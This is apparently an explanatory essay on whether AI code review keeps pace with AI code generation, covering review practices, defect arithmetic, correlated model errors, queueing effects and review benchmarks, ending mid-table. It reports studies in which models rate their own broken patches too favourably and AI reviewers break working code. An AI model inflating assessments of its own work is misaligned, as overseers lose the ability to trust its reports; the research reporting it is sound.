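# Does AI-assisted checking of code improve quality as much as AI speeds up writing it?

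## Tools that write code and tools that check it

Software grows by small edits that go through tests and review by colleagues before joining the version people use. AI tools now write code and also check it by commenting on proposed changes, writing tests, proving that programs have certain properties and searching existing code for bugs. Writing has sped up so much that *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers at a large software company, describes human review as the bottleneck. It is harder to tell whether AI checking raises the correctness of software as much as AI writing raises its volume, partly because the two kinds of tool are easy to confuse.

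### How a change reaches users

A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the current version and every earlier one. Programmers usually make their edits on a branch, a separate copy they can change without affecting the main version, and record them as commits. When the work seems ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting company GitHub, lists what a pull request includes: the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

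The automated checks usually come first. Servers build the program, scan it for known kinds of mistake and run its tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. Then a reviewer reads the diff and comments on particular lines, and the author revises. They repeat this until the reviewer approves or someone closes the pull request. Many repositories enforce these steps. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* explains that a project can require both an approving review and passing tests before the merge button works. The merged change reaches users with the next release, or within minutes on a website that updates continuously.

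Google, which reviews essentially every change, asks for three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows good practice. Often one person gives all three. Before any of this, the author can get automated comments on the draft or reread it, and nobody else spends time on faults the author fixes then.

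Here, a pull request's author is the person responsible for it, even if AI wrote the code. A reviewer is another person who checks it. An escaped defect is a fault that gets past the author, the tests and the reviewer into the merged code.

### What review is for

Formal code review began with Fagan's inspections at IBM in 1976, in which groups went through code line by line in long meetings. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists the stages of these inspections (planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework, and follow-up) and reports that they took up to three percent of total project effort. Modern review is much lighter, with one or two colleagues commenting through a web page when they have time.

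Most programmers mention bugs when asked why they review code. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft in 2012, and 44 percent of each group ranked finding defects as the top reason. But when they sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors such as a missed corner case, while 29 percent proposed cleaner or more readable code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites work at Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues, who found nearly the same share of comments about defects, 15 percent.

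Counting comments somewhat understates the value of review. One comment that prevents data loss is worth many about variable names, and programmers tidy their code before submitting it because they know someone will read it, an improvement that doesn't show up in the comments. Still, review falls well short of what people hope for, and Bacchelli and Bird have a convincing explanation. Finding defects requires a deeper understanding of the change than the other aims of review do, and reviewers often lack it. Reviewers who already know the files make deeper comments and find subtler defects.

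The other aims of review are less visible. Reviewers suggest better designs. They also learn what is changing in the system, and the author learns from them, so more than one person understands a given file. Google reports that it values review more for keeping code understandable to other engineers than for checking correctness, because code is read many more times than it is written. Review also provides accountability, since an approval records that a second person looked at the change and consented to it. Managers at Microsoft valued review partly because it stops anyone from making a change unseen.

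AI reviewers serve some of these purposes more than others. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. Over 95 percent of the comments from AI reviewers (automated systems that comment on pull requests or approve them) dealt with defects or code improvement. Human reviewers also asked what a change was meant to do, discussed its tests and passed on knowledge. An AI reviewer could therefore find faults as well as a person does and still leave a team in which nobody quite understands the code. *The End of Code Review* cites the same poor record of human bug-finding in arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection. That record helps the argument only where the purpose of review is to find bugs.

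### The jobs AI now does

The most familiar use of AI in programming is writing code. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps and can open pull requests. GitHub advertises its Copilot coding agent with the example of a programmer who files a request before lunch and comes back to a finished pull request.

AI can also help with author-side checks, in which an author has a model criticise a draft, write missing tests or look for security holes, and can act on the results before asking anyone else to look. After submission, the human reviewer can use a model similarly. Newman and colleagues describe reviewers who have AI explain an unfamiliar change, draft comments, pick out the parts that most need attention, or verify that the author dealt with earlier remarks. An AI reviewer can also post its own comments, which usually takes GitHub's Copilot less than 30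 seconds.

Those comments used to be only advice, because Copilot's reviews never counted toward the approvals that a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let Copilot's approval count, and can restrict it to chosen parts of the code. The setting is off by default. Where it is turned on, Copilot's mistakes can reach users without a person having read the change.

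An automatic gate may check less than its name suggests. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a language model at the web company Vercel that reads each pull request and labels its risk high or low. Changes to payments or authentication go to a human reviewer, while changes to styling or documentation are approved automatically. The model estimates how much harm a change could do, not whether the change is correct. That may be a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but when a change is approved automatically, the tests may be the only check on whether the code works. A risk label provides neither verification (confirming that the code works) nor alignment (agreeing on what to build and how), which the paper treats as separate.

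AI also proposes fixes, either as replacement lines inside a review comment or as whole patches. And it looks for bugs in code that other people maintain, including code that has been in use for decades. To those maintainers, the resulting bug reports often feel like more material to check, even though finding bugs is itself a form of checking.

### Three questions that separate checking from generating

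LLVM is an open-source project that builds compilers, which are programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The golden rule of its policy on AI tools is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term borrowed from the writer Nadia Eghbal. The rule covers design proposals, bug reports, security reports and review comments as well as code, so it applies to contributions that check code as well as those that add it.

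Generalised a little, the LLVM approach yields three questions to ask of any AI tool:

- Does its output change the author's own work, or add to someone else's queue?
- Who pays for a false alarm?
- Is the result fewer defects, or more submissions?

The review queue matters because reviewers' attention is scarce. A tool that saves the author an hour but takes two hours of a reviewer's time shifts work to the reviewer and increases the total. LLVM bases its rules for review tools on this concern. Contributors may use an opt-in tool that keeps a person in charge, but nobody may run a tool that publishes comments before a human has read them, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

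Developers who run a noisy checker on their own code lose time to its false alarms, so they will soon adjust it or switch it off. People who send unexamined warnings to strangers lack that incentive, because the time lost is the strangers', who can't adjust the tool or switch it off themselves.

A warning improves software only when somebody understands it, writes a correct fix and ships it. The number of bugs found can therefore rise while the program stays as faulty as it was.

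Not every addition to a review queue is bad. The LLVM project gives the example of a pull request that comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler preserves the meaning of code when rewriting it. The pull request still needs a reviewer, who has less to work out because the author did part of the checking and included the evidence.

### Where the line is hard to draw

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) describes an agent that writes a change, tests it and rewrites it before submitting. The agent scans its new code for vulnerabilities, compares newly added outside packages with a database of known flaws, searches for passwords and keys left in by accident, reviews the code for quality, and tries to fix any problems it finds before it finishes the pull request. A warning leads the agent to change the draft, while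 a false alarm wastes some computing time and perhaps causes a needless edit. But each finished pull request is one more for a person to read. Because the same product lowers the number of faults in each submission and raises the number of submissions, it makes sense to count the two effects separately.

The loop also doesn't replace an independent reviewer. Google values code review for giving authors feedback "unbiased by an author's perspective", which an agent can hardly offer on its own patch. If it misread the request when it wrote the code, it may well misread it again when it checks. Yet self-review is common. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewer commented on agent-written code, and in 94 percent of them the same agent had both written and reviewed the code.

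An AI reviewer that proposes fixes both checks code and writes it. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers combine a criticism with a proposed repair more often than people do. Each repair is new code for the author to review, even though it adds no pull request, and the human reviewer also has more to read if the comment is public. Authors adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, against 56.5 percent of those from humans, and the adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity. A rejected suggestion was not necessarily a false alarm, since the author may have agreed with the criticism but solved the problem differently. Even so, authors rejected about five AI suggestions for every one they adopted, and somebody spent time on most of the rejected ones.

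AI bug-finding tools cause the most friction when their reports are submitted to open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what goes into it. Stenberg (2026), who has long received such reports as the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that they are easy to generate, hard to process and rarely contain fixes. Each takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, whereas some now get hundreds at once.

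Yet Stenberg's own project, curl, runs AI code analysers and AI review bots. Outsiders use the same technology and may even find the same bugs, but they send curl's developers a stack of submissions. When the developers run the tools themselves, they choose when to look at the output and how much noise to tolerate, so the tools work as an author-side check.

People who use AI to find bugs can take on some of the work their reports create for maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, handling most of the false alarms themselves. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, adds that seven researchers confirmed the problems by hand and worked out solutions, spending about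 two days on each project, and that maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 by mid-November. The security firm Trail of Bits went further and submitted its own patches, which maintainers still have to review but don't have to write. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 public pull requests and 37 patches already merged at the time of the announcement.

Findings far outnumber repairs in the same initiative's running tally. Of 2,036 potential bugs, Trail of Bits lists 466 with a merged fix and 213 with a fix still open. The other 1,357 had no listed fix. More fixes will be merged with time, and some reports turned out not to need one, but so far only the 466 merged fixes have improved the software.

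### What "as much as" could mean

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team merges 100 changes a month and 10 of them contain a defect that checking missed. After the team adopts AI for both writing and checking, it merges 200 changes a month, and better checking cuts the share with a missed defect from 10 percent to 6. The number of defective changes still rises from 10 to 12 a month, because the improvement in checking is too small to offset the doubled output.

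| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per month | 100 | 200 |
| Escaped defects per change | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Total escaped defects per month | 10 | 12 |
| Correct changes delivered per month | 90 | 188 |

Defects per change fell by 40 percent, so any single change deserves more trust than before. Total escaped defects still rose by a fifth, because growth in the number of changes more than offset the lower defect rate. Correct changes delivered per month more than doubled. These figures can support the claims that quality improved, that it got worse, and that the team has never done better.

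The right measure depends on who is asking. Someone deciding whether to merge a pull request cares about defects per change. Users and on-call engineers are affected by the total number of defects. A manager waiting for many features will look at the number of correct changes delivered.

Each reading can also mislead. Defects per change depends on the size of each change, so a team that splits the same work into twice as many pull requests will lower the figure without writing better code. The total number of defects counts a crash in the payment system and a misaligned button as one each. Correct changes delivered can rise without any improvement in checking. If the share of faulty changes had stayed at 10 percent, the team above would still have gone from 90 correct changes to 180. Correct changes delivered can also stall for reasons unrelated to faults. If reviewers could get through only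 120 changes a month, the other 80 would sit in the queue, correct or not.

Nobody can count escaped defects directly, since the undiscovered ones are by definition missing from the count. Researchers and companies use stand-ins:

- Reverts are changes that undo an earlier merged change.
- Follow-up fixes are later changes that repair a fault in an earlier one.
- Incidents are failures in running software that are serious enough to need an urgent response.
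- Comment acceptance is the share of review comments or suggestions that the author acts on.

Reverts, fixes and incidents reveal only the faults that someone noticed, and matching a fault to its cause takes investigation. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced follow-up fixes by looking up which earlier pull request had last changed the repaired lines. This method can wrongly identify a harmless reorganisation of the code as the cause. When a language model re-examined 1,168 such matches, it upheld only 736. Comment acceptance shows whether authors acted on a comment, which does not establish that the comment was right. A hurried author may ignore a correct warning, and one developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had seen people act on AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense and introduced new problems.

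## When better checking keeps pace with faster writing

A short formula shows how much better checking must become to offset a given rise in output. Suppose a team merges V changes a month, and each arrives with an average of d defects. An AI check finds a share a of those defects, human reviewers find a share h of the ones it missed, and authors fix everything that either finds. The number of escaped defects per month is then

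E = V × d × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If output grows by a factor g and reviewers stay as careful as before, the AI check must catch a share 1 − 1/g of all defects to hold E steady. That share is half when output doubles, 80 percent when it grows fivefold and 90 percent when it grows tenfold.

The formula is always arithmetically correct if h is the share reviewers find of the defects the AI check missed. Nobody knows that share in advance, so the natural shortcut is to take the share reviewers find when they work alone and assume they will find the same share of the defects the AI misses. This independence assumption holds only if those defects are no harder for a person to spot than any others.

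### A worked example

A hypothetical team merges 100 changes a month, with an average of 0.3 defects each. Reviewers find half the defects, so 15 escape. When AI doubles the number of changes, reviewers have half as much time for each one and find only 30 percent of the defects, so 42 escape. If the team adds an AI check that finds 60 percent of defects, and reviewers still find 30 percent of the rest, 16.8 escape. The check would have to find about 64 percent to bring the number back to 15. But if reviewers trust the 60 percent check and find only a tenth of the defects it misses, 21.6 escape.

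| Illustrative case | V | a | h | Escaped defects per change | Total escaped defects | Correct changes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 15 | 85 |
| Output doubles, reviewers overloaded | 200 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 42 | 158 |
| AI check added | 200 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.084 | 16.8 | 183 |
| Better AI check | 200 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 15 | 185 |
| Reviewers lean on the AI check | 200 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 21.6 | 178 |

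The last column assumes that no change has more than one defect.

Doubling output without an AI check makes each change less trustworthy and nearly triples the total number of escaped defects, but the team delivers 73 more correct changes a month. With the 60 percent check, each change is much safer than before AI and the number of correct changes more than doubles, but slightly more defects still reach users in total. Checking keeps pace in all three senses only at 64 percent. When reviewers rely on the tool, each change is still safer than before AI, but the total number of escaped defects is 44 percent higher.

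When reviewers are overloaded, an AI check needs to find about 29 percent of defects to keep a single change as safe as before, and 64 percent to keep the total number of missed defects from rising.

The example also shows how a team could misread its own records. Reviewers caught 15 defects a month before AI and catch 18 after the doubling, because there are more to catch. A manager who counts defects found in review would see an improvement even though escapes nearly tripled. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, uses a similar formula and points out that institutions adjust to the errors they observe, which are the ones they catch.

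AI review may not reach 64 percent on hard cases. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review patches for Django, a web framework, including 55 that looked plausible but were wrong. The models accepted between 45 and 78 percent of the wrong patches, depending on the model and its effort setting, which puts a between 0.22 and 0.55. Ordinary defects are presumably easier to find than ones selected for looking right.

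### When the checks miss the same defects

In the doubled-output example, with 60 defects a month, suppose an AI check finds 60 percent of defects and reviewers would find 30 percent on their own. The number that escape both checks depends on how many of the same defects they find. It ranges from 6, if reviewers find only defects that the AI misses, to 24, if they find only defects that the AI also finds. If the AI and reviewers detect defects independently, an average of 16.8 escape.

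The classic evidence on overlapping blind spots comes from N-version programming, a technique for safety-critical systems in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. The technique relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each student worked separately from the same specification to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more.

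Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Several students had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Being taught at different universities didn't help much, since the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

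Knight and Leveson tested programmers writing code, but their result applies quite directly to reviewers. Engineers had proposed testing critical software by running two versions and accepting any output that matched. A mistake shared by both versions always passes this check. Likewise, a reviewer who shares the programmer's misconception about angles will approve the programmer's code. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests tend to remove one-off slips, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones that many people would make. They cautioned that this was a single experiment with small programs, and did not conclude that using multiple versions is useless.

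Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

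Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times on its own. Voting helped far less with the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times.

Results on contest problems, which cover a wider range of tasks, are similar. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models attempt 224 such problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30 percent when all the solutions came from one model. Mixing models made much more difference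 than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

The overlap in errors may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, mainly from multiple-choice questions, that models' errors are more alike when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, but an unexpected event can make all forecasters wrong at once, so this figure is weak evidence about code. Beyond the programming experiments, the two results give a reason not to treat a second opinion from another leading model as independent.

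### Models reviewing their own code

If shared blind spots matter, a model should be worst at checking code it wrote itself. This effect seems to exist but looks small on real pull requests. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, took 500 pull requests written by Anthropic's Claude Code and 500 by OpenAI's Codex, and had a model from each company review all of them. In the Claude-written changes, Claude Opus 4.7 found 60 percent of the known serious bugs and GPT-5.5 found 62 percent. In the Codex-written changes, GPT-5.5 found 50.5 percent and Claude found 53.7 percent. Each model therefore trailed the other by two or three points on code from its own family. Claude found a larger share of the bugs in Claude-written code than in Codex-written code, so the kind of bug evidently mattered more than which model wrote it. The post gives no margins of error, and Caridad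 works for Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer and has built a feature that sends each change to the other company's model.

A second model finds some errors that the first misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent.

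Song's figures can also be used to test the independence assumption directly. Of the 150 errors, one review in the mixed pair found 56 and the other found 64. Independent reviews would together have found about 96 different errors, but the pair found 85. The formula at the start of this section would have overestimated the pair's total by about 11. The study is small, only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and an automatic matching rule decided which errors counted as found. The mixed pair also did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

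Whether a model reviews code in a new conversation seems to matter, as well as which model does the reviewing. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate the patches for correctness, then ran tests to see which worked. When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a working patch scored higher than a broken one about 99 percent of the time. When it rated its patch in the same reply in which it had written it, the figure was 89 percent. The inflated scores went mostly to broken patches. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect by itself. Starting the review in a new session is therefore an easy remedy for this part of the problem.

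Some evidence suggests that a separate review by an AI model can often catch weaknesses that the model failed to avoid when writing the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that an automated solver had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to check it for security problems. The models flagged 70 of them. But every sample was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent, and the test doesn't show how often self-review raises false alarms.

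A review can also break working code, which the formula leaves out. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then rewrote either their own solutions or each other's without running them.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
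| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Here GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own work, while a reviewer from another company made Claude's work worse. The reviewer's strength relative to the writer seems to matter more than its independence. A better draft has fewer defects to fix and more working code that a reviewer could break.

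To account for this, we can add a term to the formula, b, for the defects that a check adds per change. Escaped defects become V × (d × (1 − a) + b) × (1 − h). In the illustrative case with the 60 percent check, setting b to 0.04 raises the total from 16.8 to 22.4, which is worse than having reviewers rely on the tool. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because the reviewer's version replaced the draft automatically. In ordinary review, an author can reject a bad suggestion, and tests run before the merge.

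### How people respond to the check

The formula treats V, a and h as separate dials. In practice, turning one of them moves the others.

Reviewers with too much to read look less closely, with good reason. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members either do tasks by hand or check AI drafts. Each extra minute spent checking a draft catches fewer errors than the minute before, and some errors are missed however long the check takes. An extra minute also delays every task in the queue, so a longer queue means more total delay. In the model, a congested team does best by accepting more safe-looking drafts without checking them and spending less time even on those that look risky. In the formula, h falls because V has risen, even if no reviewer is careless.

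Patent offices provide some evidence that this happens to real experts. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

An AI check can also reduce h by making reviewers feel that somebody has already looked. In experiments, reviewers tend to follow AI comments, which draws their attention to the places the AI has marked and away from the defects it missed, where human review is still needed. In the worked example, when h falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of defects that the AI check must find to keep the total at 15 rises from 64 to 72 percent.

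Fast checking may also increase V. A programmer who knows that an AI reviewer will respond within a minute loses little by submitting a half-finished draft to see what comes back. If a check finds 60 percent of defects, a team can merge two and a half times as many changes before the total returns to its level without the check. In the example, the total would be back at 42 once the team merged 500 changes a month.

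*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economics paper, models a similar problem in academic peer review. In the model, producing an ambitious paper used to take enough effort to deter weaker researchers, so editors could infer something about a submission's quality from its appearance. Generative AI lets weaker researchers imitate stronger ones, which makes it harder for editors to direct reviewers to the work that deserves them. In code review, a clear description and a full set of tests similarly used to suggest that the author had taken care, but a coding agent now produces both in minutes. This is an argument by analogy, though, and the size of the effect in software is an open question.

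### The slowest stage limits the whole

In the example so far, every change gets merged. If the team insists on careful review, many changes will wait instead, which limits how many correct changes the team delivers.

Economists call this a weak-link problem. When a product needs several tasks and none can replace another, output depends on the task that improves least. Michael Kremer's 1993 version is called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) apply the idea to software, which they model as a chain of stages. Lines of code become files, then commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new work, such as reviewing the pieces and fitting them together.

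How much of a gain in coding remains after the next stage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of either input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so more code is a poor substitute for someone who understands it. Roughly, if human effort became 10 percent more expensive relative to AI output, a firm would raise its ratio of AI output to human effort by only 2.5 percent.

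The consequences are stark when the amount of human effort is fixed. Let A be the factor by which the supply of code grows, and θ the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the supply of code rises by a single percent. With an elasticity of 0.25, the model of Demirer and colleagues has the output of the next stage grow by a factor of

(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.5. Doubling the code then raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26 percent, and even an unlimited supply would raise it no further. One stage later, with the same values, the largest possible gain is 10 percent. If the elasticity were one, doubling the code would raise output by 41 percent, ten times the code would more than triple it, and output could keep rising without limit as code increased.

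A tool therefore helps more near the end of the development process, because an improvement in review passes through fewer stages before release than an equal improvement in typing speed. This is a strong argument for using AI to check code, as long as it reduces reviewers' work instead of giving them more to read.

The 0.25 estimate deserves some caution. Demirer and colleagues inferred it from the way gains shrink along the chain among GitHub developers, whose coding activity rose far more than their releases. Scarce human effort would produce that pattern, but so would a large increase in trivial code or a lack of demand for more releases. Their calculation also holds human effort at the later stages constant, although developers can use the time they save writing code to review one another's work. The estimate describes the tools of 2022 to early 2026, and human effort at the review stage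 would no longer be a limit if AI output came to need no review.

Their model also assumes that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. Real teams can merge some changes without human review, as the automatic approvals at Vercel show. A team short of reviewers can keep its standards and let changes wait, as in the weak-link model, or it can read less and merge everything, in which case h falls and defects escape. Most teams probably do some of both, so neither a stable defect rate nor a short queue is enough on its own to show that checking has kept pace.

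### Too many drafts or poor drafts

A review queue can grow because there are more changes to review or because each change takes more work. For example, a team might have 100 hours a month for review and 100 changes that take an hour each. If AI doubles the number of changes, the team needs 200 hours. If the number stays the same but the drafts are so poor that each takes two hours of comments and corrections, the team also needs 200 hours and ends the month with the same 100-hour backlog.

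Researchers who study overloaded reviewing make the same distinction. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines "verification pressure" as the number of incoming claims times the effort of checking each one, divided by the capacity for checking. When this ratio exceeds one, reviewers have to choose what to verify. In Chen and Stratton's model of software work (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026), AI changes both the quantity and the quality of what programmers submit, and either change can make review the bottleneck.

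A team can tell a volume problem from a quality problem by looking at its reviews. If volume is the problem, changes wait longer for a review to start, but the average review takes as many comments and rounds of revision as before. If quality is the problem, comments and revisions per change increase. Chen and Stratton found that both increased after firms adopted coding agents, which suggests that volume was not the only problem.

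When good drafts arrive faster than a team can review them, the team needs more review capacity or fewer changes to review. It can train more reviewers, stop requiring a full reading of low-risk changes, or limit how many pull requests one author may have open. An AI reviewer helps if people can safely skip what it has covered. Asking authors to check their drafts more thoroughly would achieve little, because the drafts already have few problems.

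When drafts are poor, extra reviewers would spend their time sending work back. It is better to improve changes before review by giving the coding agent clearer requests, running tests and having authors do their own checks.

Poor AI drafts can also slow a team down while appearing to save it time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking a draft and repairing any errors that escape takes less human time, on average, than doing the job by hand. Even then, tasks can wait longer, because a few very long repairs hold up everything behind them. Suppose a single worker receives an average of four tasks every ten hours, at random times, and each takes exactly two hours by hand. By the standard queueing formula their model uses, a task waits an average of four hours before the worker starts on it. Now suppose AI writes the drafts, and checking each one takes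 half an hour, but one in ten later needs 12 hours of repair. The average task then takes 1.7 hours instead of two, but the average wait rises to almost ten hours.

In the worked example, with 200 changes a month and overloaded reviewers, an AI check had to find 64 percent of defects to bring the total back to 15. The total would also be 15 if authors instead removed half the defects before submitting and the cleaner drafts took half as long to review, because reviewers would then have time to find half of the remaining defects, as they did before AI. An author-side check can therefore have a lower detection rate if it saves reviewers enough time. It would need to find somewhat more than half if, as Knight and Leveson suspected, the defects that survive one check are the ones that everybody tends to miss.

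## How many known bugs AI reviewers find

The worked example assumed a value for the share of defects that an AI check finds. Researchers estimate this share with benchmarks. A review benchmark has a set of past pull requests, an answer key listing the problems in each one, and a grader that decides whether a review mentions those problems. The usual scores are recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that point to real defects. Errors or omissions in the answer key can make both scores inaccurate.

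### Why past review comments make a poor answer key

The easiest answer key to build is the set of comments that human reviewers left at the time. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared six earlier datasets of this kind. Four of them used BLEU, which counts the word sequences an AI comment shares with the human one, so a comment that describes the right bug in other words scores badly. Newer benchmarks often have a language model judge whether two comments describe the same problem, but many still treat the human comments as the correct answers. For example, *SWE-PRBench* (2026) relies on what engineers wrote while reviewing 350 pull requests.

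When a tool is scored against human review comments, a real bug that it finds and the humans missed counts as a false alarm. Human reviewers also leave nitpicks, which code authors sometimes accept for social reasons, and a tool can raise its score by making the same nitpicks. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT wrote 1,290 review comments, and 1,189 of them matched nothing a human reviewer had written. Its precision would be 8 percent by this measure, but the true figure could be far higher because a comment without a human match may still be correct.

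*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses tests instead of comparing comments. A coding agent revises the patch according to the AI review, and the revision passes if it satisfies a test derived from the human reviewer's comment. This rewards reviews that lead to working fixes, but the test can still require the fix the human preferred. In one example, the AI review proposed raising a field's maximum length, and the revision failed because the test checked the source code for a different type of field.

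A bug that somebody confirmed and repaired makes a firmer answer key.

### How CRBugBench works

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from such bugs and published it in October 2026. It has 1,000 public tasks from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages, and 800 more from two very large repositories at one company.

Half of the public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the merge. To find these bugs, the researchers collected review discussions from merged pull requests and removed comments that bots had written or the author had rejected. They then had a language model discard remarks about style, naming and other matters that aren't bugs. A sample of 8,639 discussions yielded 865 bugs.

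The other half contain a bug that somebody reported after the merge and a later pull request fixed. The researchers traced each fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug, using the error-prone tracing of repaired lines described earlier, and then screened out vague bug reports. Because the method needs old lines that the fix changed or deleted, it misses bugs whose fix only adds code, such as a forgotten check.

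For each task, the agent gets an isolated copy of the project as it stood before the pull request, with all later history deleted. It also gets the proposed change with its title and description, and it can search and run the code. Nobody tells the agent that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three AI models from different companies decide by majority vote whether each finding matches the known bug. On 40 reviews that the researchers graded themselves, the panel agreed with them almost perfectly. The researchers also inspected 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the material provided.

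The main score is recall within the top five, the share of tasks in which the known bug is among the agent's first five findings. The score has a cutoff because a busy author will read only a limited number of comments.

### Detection rates in 2026

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the known bugs in the public tasks, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier. An Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average.

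| Model | Findings per review | Known bug ranked first | In top five, caught before merge | In top five, found after merge | In top five, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.5 | 36% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
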